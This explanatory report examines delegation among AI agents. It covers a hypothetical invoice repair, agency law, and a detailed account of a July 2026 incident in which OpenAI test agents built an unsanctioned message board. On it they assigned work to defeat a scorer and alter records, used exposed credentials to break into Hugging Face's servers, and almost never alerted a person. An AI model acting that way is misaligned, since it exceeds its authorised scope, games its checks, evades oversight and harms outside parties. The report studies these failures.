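# Whether AI agents should be able to assign work to one another

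## What it means for one AI agent to assign work to another

An AI agent is a computer program that takes actions to pursue a goal, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. A person usually states the goal in ordinary language. Developers give an AI model tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, and write the code, called "scaffolding", that connects the tools to the model. The model then plans, acts, looks at what happened and plans again, with much less human help than older software needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents in roughly this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes them more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", a phrase quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

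Developers often run several agents on one job. In June 2025 Anthropic described how it built a research assistant in which a lead agent plans the research and assigns parts of it to other agents, which search at the same time and send back condensed results. The company found this design worthwhile when the work splits into parallel parts, includes more material than one model can take in at once, or involves many complicated tools. It found the design a poor fit for work, including most programming, in which every agent needs the same background or the parts depend heavily on one another. It also judged that agents were not yet good at delegating to one another in real time. That judgement is now dated, as Anthropic's own programming tool offers teams of agents that divide up work among themselves. According to the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an expert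 group at the intergovernmental economic organisation treats the ability to break down and delegate tasks as part of what separates "agentic AI" from a single agent.

When there are multiple agents, someone or something has to decide which agent does what. This can be a person, a fixed program, or another agent. If it is another agent, an agent can work hard and competently on a task that no person approved.

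### The invoice repair and the terms it needs

Suppose Mara's company has a program that exports invoices, and the export keeps failing. She approves one task, "repair the failing invoice export". Her agents may read and write one repository (the store that holds a program's source code), run the tests, and spend up to $50, and they must finish by Friday. Three agents work for her. A planner breaks the job into steps and directs the other two, a coder and a tester, because Mara set it up that way.

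Mara is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and who can approve its work. Writers on computer security use the word more loosely. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of delegation, counts the agent itself as a principal, one with credentials "but no independent intent". That usage doesn't help identify who approved a task, since a program cannot be held responsible for an approval.

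The *scope* of Mara's approval is its limits on purpose, actions, resources, budget and time. Within that scope, her agents have *authority*, meaning a right, traceable to a principal who granted it, to do or order something. *Permission* is whatever the computer system lets an agent do, whether or not anyone wants it done.

A *request* is a message asking an agent to do something, and the agent is free to decline. An *assignment* is a task that someone gives an agent, expecting the agent to carry it out. *Sub-delegation* is when an agent passes all or part of an assigned task to another agent, as the planner does when it assigns the coder to change the export code. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a framework for authorising agents, includes the same step in its model, where a human delegates authority to an agent and the agent may pass parts of that authority to another.

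An agent's *peer* is another agent that has no right to direct it. The coder and the tester are peers. Capability doesn't affect this. If Mara replaced the coder with a far stronger model, the new coder would still have no right to direct the tester.

### Two pairs that are easy to confuse

The same message can be an assignment or a request, depending on who sends it. "Run the export tests again" is an assignment when the planner sends it to the tester, but it is a request when it comes from the coder, and the tester can then decline without defying Mara.

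*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that language models are not good at distinguishing requests from assignments. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, expect an agent to be reluctant to challenge or reject a request from a person or another agent, because training has made models eager to follow instructions and to please. They borrow a term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. In current AI systems, they write, that zone includes everything that does not trigger a safety filter or break a system instruction. Their argument is based on how models are built and on human organisations, not on experiments with delegation. If it is even roughly right, the distinction between request and assignment disappears in practice unless a designer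 builds it in, because any sender can direct an agent that does whatever it reads.

Assigning work can also give an agent access that no one authorised. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a company that gives a finance assistant access to a database of customer transactions so that it can help with quarterly reports. The assistant asks a second agent to summarise recent transactions for certain accounts. The second agent can then work on customer records, although no policy granted it that access, because the finance assistant's privileges were passed on with the request. The article calls this a "ghost permission". Its author is developing a protocol to prevent this and so has a stake in the problem being large, but the example does not depend on the protocol.

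An agent can also have authority without permission, as when Mara authorises the repair but the coder's password for the repository has expired. This is a nuisance, but it is easy to notice because the work stops, and someone then fixes the password. When an agent has permission without authority, there is no such signal, because the system works normally.

The word "authorisation" causes some of the confusion, because security engineers use it for the check on what an agent may access, which is permission in the sense above. An agent can prove its identity, pass that check and still be doing something that no human decided on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that an agent not treat another agent's output as proof of authorisation, and that it check at the moment of acting that its own principal approves the request.

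### Delegation as a plan

Researchers were working on delegation between software agents long before language models could delegate. In the standard reference, *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) set out to define precisely what it means for one agent to act "on behalf of" another. The core of their account, restated in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999), is that agent A delegates to agent B when A needs or likes some action of B's and includes that action in its own plan.

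The task that agent A delegates is written as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action should bring about. If A delegates an action, it also delegates some result of that action. If A delegates a result, it also delegates at least one action that would produce it, possibly one that A has never thought of. *Delegates(A B τ)* means that A delegates the task to B, and *Adopts(B A τ)* means that B takes on the task for A and keeps it as a goal only for as long as A does.

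In this theory, A can delegate to B without the two talking. In weak delegation, A sees that B is going to do something useful anyway and relies on it. For example, a tester that plans its afternoon around a code change it expects from the coder has weakly delegated that change, and the coder may never know. Strict delegation requires an agreement in which A asks or orders, B accepts, and both know that A is counting on B and that B has committed itself. Accepted assignments and accepted requests are both strict delegation, so the theory does not need to distinguish between them.

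Delegation also varies in how much A spells out. It is closed when A specifies every step and B only executes them, and open when A names a result and lets B decide how to achieve it. "Repair the failing invoice export" is an open delegation. Falcone and Castelfranchi think some openness is unavoidable, because the delegating agent usually lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge the work requires. B may also do more than A asked, which they call overhelp. A often welcomes this. The result also needs checking, which A can do itself, leave to B, assign to a third agent, or skip.

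They noticed that combining these features can leave two agents working on a plan "that nobody knows fully", which matters a good deal for Mara. This can happen when A gives B only part of a plan, so that B need not know the rest, and gives it openly, so that A need not know how B does its part. Each part is known to at least one agent, but no agent or person has to know the whole.

The theory covers beliefs, goals and commitments but not A's right to ask, so A can meet every condition for strict delegation without having any right to give B work. The 1998 paper acknowledges this gap when it discusses conflicts in which B steps outside its role. It says the matter goes beyond its plan-based analysis and doesn't pursue it. Tomašev and colleagues, who build on that paper, define delegation as also transferring authority and responsibility, so that somebody is accountable for the outcome.

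### What agency law adds

Lawyers have dealt with the right to delegate for much longer. In the United States, the usual statement of the rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of the common law that courts often cite but that is not a statute. An agency relationship begins when a principal shows that she assents to an agent acting on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. The agent's actual authority comes from what the principal has said or done, as the agent reasonably understands it.

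An agent may appoint a sub-agent only with actual or apparent authority to do so (§ 3.15). Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority. Both kinds of authority must come from the principal, so an agent cannot create authority by claiming to have it.

Two other provisions are relevant to agents that work side by side. An agent that appoints a sub-agent stays responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. An agent must also comply with lawful instructions from the principal "and persons designated by the principal" (§ 8.09). In the invoice repair, Mara has designated the planner to give instructions, but she has not designated the coder to instruct the tester or the tester to instruct anybody.

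Agency law applies to AI agents only by analogy. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on the subject, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as an intermediary. A human agent who appoints a careless sub-agent can be held liable, but an AI agent cannot, so a person or company has to take on the responsibility that the law would leave with the appointing agent. Designers can still adopt the law's rule about appointment unchanged, so that an agent passes on work only if a principal has given it the authority to do so.

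The law is less clear about how far an approval extends. Authority covers what the principal's words state or imply. Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, a teaching text, gives the example of someone who has agreed to repair a car's brakes. The owner need not expressly authorise the use of a half-inch socket, and has not authorised a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Whether the repairer may order parts is less clear. Similarly, Mara's approval clearly covers editing the export code and clearly doesn't cover replacing the company's billing system, but a good deal of ordinary repair work lies somewhere between the two.

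### Three ways to arrange the work

The simplest arrangement is one coordinator with workers. Anthropic's research assistant works this way, and so do the "subagents" in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A main agent starts the subagents, gives them work and gets their results back. The software engineer Addy Osmani points out in *Claude Code Swarms* that subagents cannot talk to each other. Every assignment comes from the main agent, so it is fairly easy to tell who told whom to do what.

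In another arrangement, which Claude Code's agent teams also support, peers message each other directly. Each teammate is a full agent with its own inbox, and it can share findings with the others or dispute theirs without going through the lead. A coding agent can ask a testing agent which invoice broke the export and get an immediate answer. It can also send instructions such as "copy this file" or "delete that table", and the recipient can't tell from the channel whether the sender has any right to ask.

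A *delegation board* is a shared place where agents post tasks and claim tasks posted by other agents. According to Anthropic's documentation, teammates in an agent team share a task list and claim work from it; the list also tracks which tasks must wait for others. An agent that posts a task to a board may not know who will do it, and the agent that claims the task may know little about who wanted it done. Anthropic designed its task list, and a user decides to start the team, but boards can also appear without anyone deciding to create one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another assigned and sub-delegated tasks on an unsanctioned message board.

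Real systems mix the three. A Claude Code team has a lead, inboxes and a task list, so an agent in it can receive work by any of these routes.

### The tester asks for customer records

In the invoice example, the coder has a theory about the fault, but the tester cannot reproduce it with the test data in the repository. The export seems to fail only for certain real customers.

The tester can message another agent, an operations agent that works for Jon and can read and copy the customer database. The tester asks it to copy some customer records so that the fault can be reproduced.

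The message is sensible, and no one has lied or broken into anything. The tester requested the records only for the repair that Mara approved, and the operations agent has permission to copy them. If it agrees, the two agents have a strict delegation in Falcone and Castelfranchi's sense, with a goal, an acceptance and a commitment.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants whose work affects people other than their user, identifies three questions to settle in such cases: which principal the assistant represents, whether the approval is valid for that principal, and whether the action stays within scope. The operations agent represents Jon, who may never have heard of the invoice export. The approval behind the message, if there is one, is Mara's, and it names one repository and does not mention customer data.

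The operations agent may not be able to see even that much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a user's task loses detail as agents pass it along. One agent summarises it, the next gets only a partial description, and the credential that reaches a tool may identify the running software but not the user. The operations agent could receive just a single line from a tester, with no mention of Mara, Friday, the $50 or the repository.

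Suppose the records are copied. Who approved that? One could say that Mara did when she approved the repair, just as a car owner who wants working brakes presumably wants the parts ordered. One could also say that Jon did when he gave his agent free access to the database, that the tester did by asking, or that the operations agent did by agreeing.

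## The message board on which OpenAI agents assigned each other work, July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had approved it. OpenAI had given each agent a cybersecurity test to solve on its own, but the agents found a way to write to one another and set up a message board, where they assigned each other work.

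The main evidence comes from Wijk and colleagues, a team of two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. They and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report drew partly on their findings, so agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation.

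Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, which searched and classified the text. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators checked what they could by hand but couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. Most of their counts are estimates based on the agents' classifications. OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public details from their report.

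### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a target program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve secret data, called the flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI's researchers were the principals, and they limited the scope to one target and one flaw.

Many agents had an impossible task. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, by OpenAI's count. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so the board mostly attracted agents with little chance of finishing the work OpenAI had given them.

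From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents at once, some with budgets large enough to keep working for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a single internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration with other agents, among other things. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

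The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal service. Any agent with the minimal permissions needed to install software could also leave entries there for others to read. The agents' permissions therefore let them write to each other, though no one had authorized them to run a message board.

### From one request to hundreds of assignments

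On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a short request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board.

The next morning a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. It asked the board's founder for its notes, and the founder sent a file of findings and unfinished projects, reasoning that the newcomer "can take over research". The newcomer was the board's main coordinator for the next two days. No one had appointed it, and the founder had no authority to hand over, but the newcomer had the notes and enough budget to use them.

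By then agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Based on the published paper on ExploitGym, they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they did not simply submit it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI was running no such check and that the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. An OpenAI researcher could have told them this, but much of the work they assigned each other over the following days was meant to defeat the check.

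The coordinator divided the effort into three main lines of work: replacing the test programs with easier versions, altering the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the scoring. Only a few of its early assignments were to look for a legitimate solution to its own task. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, and those agents often delegated parts of the work to others.

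While it was active, the coordinator sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% at first, on 9 July, to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become busier. These percentages are rough because they compare counts from two different ways of recognising an assignment. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly a half. No one had put the coordinator in charge, yet it influenced the work of a good part of the board, including agents it had never contacted.

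One of the coordinator's projects shows how sub-delegation worked. An agent called 49903 had suggested that agents leave behind small programs to report how the scorer behaved after they had submitted their answers and shut down. A few agents tried this, but interest faded. The coordinator then revived the idea, made a series of agents responsible for it, and told them to recruit others that were close to the end of their budgets. One recruit got technical help from half a dozen agents and sent back a fragment of information about the scorer. Such an experiment could cause the recruit to fail its own test, which was the only task OpenAI had given it.

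Recruiters sometimes applied pressure. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it to honour the commitment, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A was free to decline its peers' requests, but it had earlier reasoned as though it had received an order: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It appears to have decided to go ahead, though the investigators did not confirm that it did.

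Another agent, 53927, agreed to run a risky test after a peer urged it to, and announced that it would report back. Its transcript ends right after the test. Within minutes, other agents posted warnings on the board not to repeat it.

### A call for credentials

At about 08:00 UTC on 9 July, shortly before it handed over its work, the founder found a Hugging Face dataset that it thought might be useful, but access required approval. It asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that question. OpenAI dates the agents' first requests for Hugging Face material to 8 July, but those were for public material.

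More than 24 hours later, an agent called 38148c took up the search, found working credentials that their owners had left exposed online, and posted them to the board. The two reports give times for this within a minute of each other, at about 09:40 on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues say there were two credentials and OpenAI says there were 14, but the difference doesn't affect the chain of events.

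It is also unclear who gave 38148c the job. When it found the credentials, it reasoned that it must "immediately report to MARB", which suggests that an agent called MARB051 had assigned the search. The investigators think this likely but couldn't check, because they had left OpenAI's premises by the time they added the episode. If they are right, the founder's open question had become an assignment from a different agent.

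Early on 11 July, an agent called 38148c found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it. MARB051 stopped what it was doing, raised an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. The agents had already got round their isolation, and they went on to break into outside systems, including Hugging Face's.

Hundreds of agents switched to the attack that day. Two of them, JAN183411 and LILY, took on the role of assigning others to separate parts of it, which the agents called "lanes". The investigators estimate that about 700 agents took part, and that by the afternoon about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% joined in, although some may have done so only briefly.

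The first coordinator sent out some assignments once the attack was under way, but did not lead it. It was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the machines that ran the test programs, though it thought one unlikely. The agents that took on this work found none.

The attack faded for reasons that had little to do with the board. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected its agents to the break-in the next day.

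OpenAI had approved a test against one target program. The founder asked for ideas, then for credentials, and within three days hundreds of agents were working their way through another company's computers. Each step was meant to help with the one before it, and no agent went back to a person for approval at any step.

### Owners, holds and vetoes

So many agents shared files and tools that they needed a way to avoid undoing each other's work, and they developed one in a few days. They called the agent responsible for a file, tool or project its "owner". They used HOLD to tell others to wait or leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, STOP to call a halt, and GO to tell an agent to proceed.

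These rules sometimes worked well. One team was using a shared file in a scheme to cheat on the test, and only the file's owner was allowed to change it. When the file disappeared and the owner did not respond, a teammate with a copy considered whether breaking the one-writer rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked at what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when no one did. The owner later returned and thanked it. A careful human team might have handled the missing file in much the same way.

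At other times the rules gave very little protection. An agent posted a riskier proposal, said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it, and went ahead after about 40 seconds without a veto. That is hardly enough time for another agent to find the message on a busy board, let alone consider it. Elsewhere an agent noticed that many others were ignoring a HOLD, and one agent complained that someone had overwritten its files despite a HOLD.

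One agent got access to credentials for a cloud computing service. It noted that there were no HOLDs and that nothing on the board prohibited using such credentials outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. The agent took its peers' lack of objection as permission and assumed they had the authority to give it. They had no right to use the credentials either, so even an explicit GO from every agent on the board would not have authorized it.

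A veto could still prevent harm. An agent with access to a stolen email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It was unsure whether this was appropriate, so it asked the board to consent or veto. Agent 38148c vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. Agent 38148c had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and opened the way into the company's servers. Whether the board stopped an action therefore depended on the judgement of whichever attacker replied.

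Approval from the board even affected the investigation. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. When Wijk and colleagues asked an analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that an earlier write-up might have overstated the concern, partly because the first agent had approval from the board. The investigators described the behaviour as straightforwardly malicious and deceptive.

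### Signed messages

Any agent could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, one agent admitted that it had mixed up two names, posted as another agent and set off an unintended action. Others worried about deliberate impersonation. An agent called CDA23, an important coordinator that day, then announced that future GO messages would need a digital signature.

An agent signs a message digitally with a secret key and publishes a matching key, which anyone can use to check that the message came from the holder of the secret key. By the end of the day at least 19 agents had published keys, and together they had signed 429 messages. The investigators found agents that checked signatures properly, but also one that seems to have trusted a signature without checking it, acted on the message, and then reported that it had acted on signed authorisation.

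The scheme handled impersonation reasonably well. An agent that checked a GO from CDA23 could be confident that it came from whoever had first claimed that name and published the key. The signature did not show whether anyone had authorized CDA23 to issue a GO, and no one had, so a genuine order carried no more authority than a forged one. The agents also began using signatures after most of the attack was over, so the signatures are evidence of how the agents responded to confusion about names, but not much evidence of how the attack grew.

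### Why agents joined work they knew was out of scope

The investigators had analysis agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, roughly 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
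| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| A direct assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, only a quarter of the agents joined with an assignment or a division of labour in mind. Most had read on the board about the attack and thought it might help with their own problem. Assignments may have influenced agents that never mentioned them, but many of these agents would probably still have had enough reason to join if only assignments had been banned.

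The hope was often vague. JAN183411, the agent that gained the ability to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, reasoned that the logs there might contain something new even if every earlier attempt had failed, and that it had a large budget it could use to help others. Agents generally shared their findings without asking for anything in return, and the investigators saw no sign that they tried to benefit from the board while leaving the work to others.

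The investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unintended, and found no case in which an agent concluded that it was part of the test. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that breaking into outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it," and decided to carry on. The investigators looked for this awareness in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it's hard to say how common it was.

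Ethical doubts changed what a few agents did, but in most cases they made little difference. One agent called the activity malicious and took no part in it. Another avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain their readiness to cooperate, but the investigators were not allowed to pursue this.

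### Agents almost never considered telling a person

The investigators searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human to what other agents were doing, or considered it. They found between three and six that considered it and none that tried.

One agent considered reporting some exposed credentials but decided that this was not its task. Another recognised a serious security breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user." OpenAI had set up the test to run without a person in the conversation, so the agents had no obvious way to raise an alarm, and these two did not look for another. Others raised their concerns on the board. One agent found a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment there, although the agents using the board had probably caused the problem.

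This kind of search can miss cases, especially when the model doing the search is one of the models under investigation. But even if it missed most of them, few of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board would have thought of telling a person.

### How far the case carries over to other boards

The board was unsanctioned, and no one had decided who could use it, what they could assign or when a person had to approve an assignment. The incident therefore does not test how agents behave on a delegation board that someone has designed and is monitoring. OpenAI considers communication between agents "not inherently problematic". It trains its leading models to use an official collaboration tool that lets an agent start a small number of subagents and assign them work. It argues that the improvised board took the models outside the conditions they had trained for.

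The agents were also unusually alike. Nearly all ran the same model, many had the same or similar tasks, and those with impossible tasks sought the same thing from the scorer. This may be why they understood each other's cryptic messages at once and joined common projects so readily. Agents that serve different customers with different goals might be slower to cooperate, but the incident offers no evidence on that.

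After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the attack rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that the company uses in its products. No outsider appears to have checked this result, but it suggests that the July figures should not be read as rates for ordinary products.

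Agents have improvised message boards in at least one other case. collusion.wiki, a site where independent researchers have published their analysis, documents about 18,000 posts that agents made on public websites, mainly a little-used German-language wiki, in May and June 2026. The agents had a timed task that involved looking up facts on the web, and they were supposed to be able to read web pages but not write to them. They found a way to write anyway, asked each other for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Many received questions that other agents had already answered, so a shared answer could be very useful.

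The researchers attribute the posts to agents inside OpenAI. Many of the agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 edits on the main wiki came from addresses in Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Requests from OpenAI's page-reading tool usually followed within minutes. This is strong circumstantial evidence, although OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident does not explicitly mention the wiki. The researchers counted over 3,700 names that agents had given themselves, and they believe this group was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They could see only what the agents posted, whereas Wijk and colleagues also had access to agents' private reasoning. The posts are therefore better evidence that agents will build a shared channel than of why they follow each other on it.

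Visitors from OpenAI's addresses first appeared on the wiki on 21 June, and the agents' activity there nearly stopped the next day. On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's staff to another improvised board, used by agents taking ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Heavy traffic from agents brought down the software service on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased its messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the founder posted its request for ideas the following evening.

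## How a chain of assignments leaves what was approved

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a request for ideas. Mara's invoice repair can grow in the same gradual way, on a much smaller scale. *Out-of-scope escalation* happens when successive assignments turn a task into work that no principal approved. At least six mechanisms can cause it, and several can operate in the same job. None requires a hacker or an agent that means harm.

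### A limit disappears when an agent rewords the task

Suppose the planner tells the tester, "Reproduce the fault with the test data in the repository. Do not use customer data unless Mara approves it." The tester passes the work to a helper and writes, "Reproduce the fault. Customer data may need approval." The helper's plan reads, "Reproduce the fault, with customer data if necessary." Each version is close to the one before it, but the prohibition has gone. Anyone who compares the three messages in the log can see how the wording changed.

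*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for cases where a rule may still appear in the record but no longer controls what the agents do. In one of its illustrations, a rule against deleting files outside one folder becomes an instruction to clean up irrelevant files.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured the effect. In each task, a requirement for acting had not been met, such as a security approval for sending a document outside the company. A reviewer with the full record identified the problem. A model then wrote a hand-off, such as a summary or a plan, and an executor chose an action after reading the hand-off but not the full policy. The reviewer was right in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, which covered six model set-ups, so any loss of information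 happened after the review.

| Treatment of the requirement in the hand-off | Requirement lost its force | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Approval left for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated assurances that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Several rounds of summarising | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
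| Framed as something the agents agreed on | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Earlier approval or exception cited as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Several rounds of summarising weakened nearly every requirement, but the executor took a forbidden action in only about a third of those runs. An acceptable outcome is therefore poor evidence that the original limit reached the executor intact.

These percentages don't measure how often limits disappear in ordinary use. The tasks were synthetic, the researchers chose rewordings that might plausibly weaken a requirement, and they told the executor not to let a caveat alone stop it. The experiment is better evidence of what causes forbidden actions. The researchers took 64 hand-offs, nearly all of them damaged, and restored four details: that the action must stop, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions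 fell from 85.2% to zero. An instruction to check for authorisation, used instead, cut the rate to 1.6%, but it left the hand-off damaged for any other agent that might read it.

### A helper uses its own permissions for someone else's purpose

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place to put debugging output. The compiler wrote the output there, and the billing information was lost.

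Hardy concluded that the error occurred because the compiler had permissions from both the company and the user and no way to keep them apart. It should have used the company's permission only for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the problem to four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result.

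The tester's request for customer records meets all four conditions if Jon's operations agent copies the records. Jon gave that agent access to the database for his own work, not for Mara's repair.

The database log will look normal unless it also records whose task the agent was doing. If it did, the entry would show that the agent used Jon's permission for Mara's job without Jon's approval.

An outsider can exploit the same weakness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One email requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. The payment system can check who is calling but can't detect that the instruction came from an email.

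### An agent takes a request as an order

The coder writes to the tester, "Drop the currency tests and check the refund module next." The coder is a peer, so this is a request. The refund module also isn't part of the repair that Mara approved. The tester adds both items to its task list and starts work.

People often phrase requests to colleagues as commands, and the colleagues usually know from the organisation chart or from experience that they can refuse. An agent may have only the text of the request to judge by. One of the July agents reasoned that it should obey a coordinator that no one had appointed.

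When a chain of assignments goes beyond what was approved, the sign in the log is an agent accepting a new task from a sender with no right to direct it. The agent may also write in its reasoning that it was "assigned" or "instructed" to do the work, without asking who gave the instruction. An agent that has received hundreds of messages from peers and never declined one probably isn't distinguishing requests from assignments.

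### Agents count their peers' agreement as approval

The tester checks with the coder and a helper before asking for the customer records. Both think copying 200 records is reasonable. The tester then tells the operations agent, "The team has approved this." Three agents have agreed, but none of them can speak for Jon or widen what Mara approved.

An *approval trail* is the recorded chain that links a task to the principal who approved it. Here the trail would end with the coder and the helper. A log entry such as "approved by the team", or one that names an agent instead of a person, is a warning that the trail may stop there.

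Agreement among agents is also weaker evidence of a correct decision than it looks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 discussions in which groups of agents reached a wrong answer with 500 successful ones. The agents agreed too early in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. They stuck to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Reasoning errors were about equally common in both, which suggests that the successful groups did better mainly because they corrected their mistakes.

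Increasing the group size from three agents to seven didn't significantly change the failure rate, and groups of seven more often suppressed a correct minority. Pitre and colleagues used openly available models, many of them small, and the agents answered questions and wrote code rather than approving actions.

### Agents count silence as consent

The tester writes to the planner, "I will copy the customer records at 14:00 unless you object." The planner has finished its run and never reads the message, so the tester copies the records at 14:00.

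When an agent asks for approval and then acts without it, the log shows the question followed by the action, with no answer in between. The agent may leave too little time for a reply. In July, one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal. Reviewers can also check whether the recipient was running and had the authority to approve the action.

A principal can let silence count as approval. For example, Mara can approve a minor change in advance by telling the planner to go ahead if she hasn't replied by noon. Neither she nor Jon has given the tester such a rule.

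A related failure occurs when each agent assumes another will handle the approval. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, hand-offs that left a missing approval for the next agent to settle led to more forbidden actions than any other kind of rewording in the main comparison. In one example, the hand-off described the approval as a formality that someone would complete later. The executor noted that the approval was missing but tried to send the document anyway.

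*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which analyses agents that investigate faults, reports that in 6.8% of runs an agent met an ambiguity and went ahead without asking for clarification. This failure is broader than counting silence as consent, but it also means that nobody is given the chance to refuse.

### Permitted steps add up to something no one approved

The operations agent is allowed to read customer records, the tester is allowed to add files to the repository's test folder, and the coder is allowed to send that folder to an outside testing service. If each agent uses its permission once, in that order, customer records can leave the company. Each step may look reasonable to the agent that takes it, especially if the coder doesn't know where the new test files came from.

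O'Reilly's article on delegation gives a similar example. An agent with permission to read quarterly revenue figures asks a second agent to chart them, and the second agent sends the figures to an outside service to draw the chart. Each agent stays within its scope as it understands it, but the figures have left the company.

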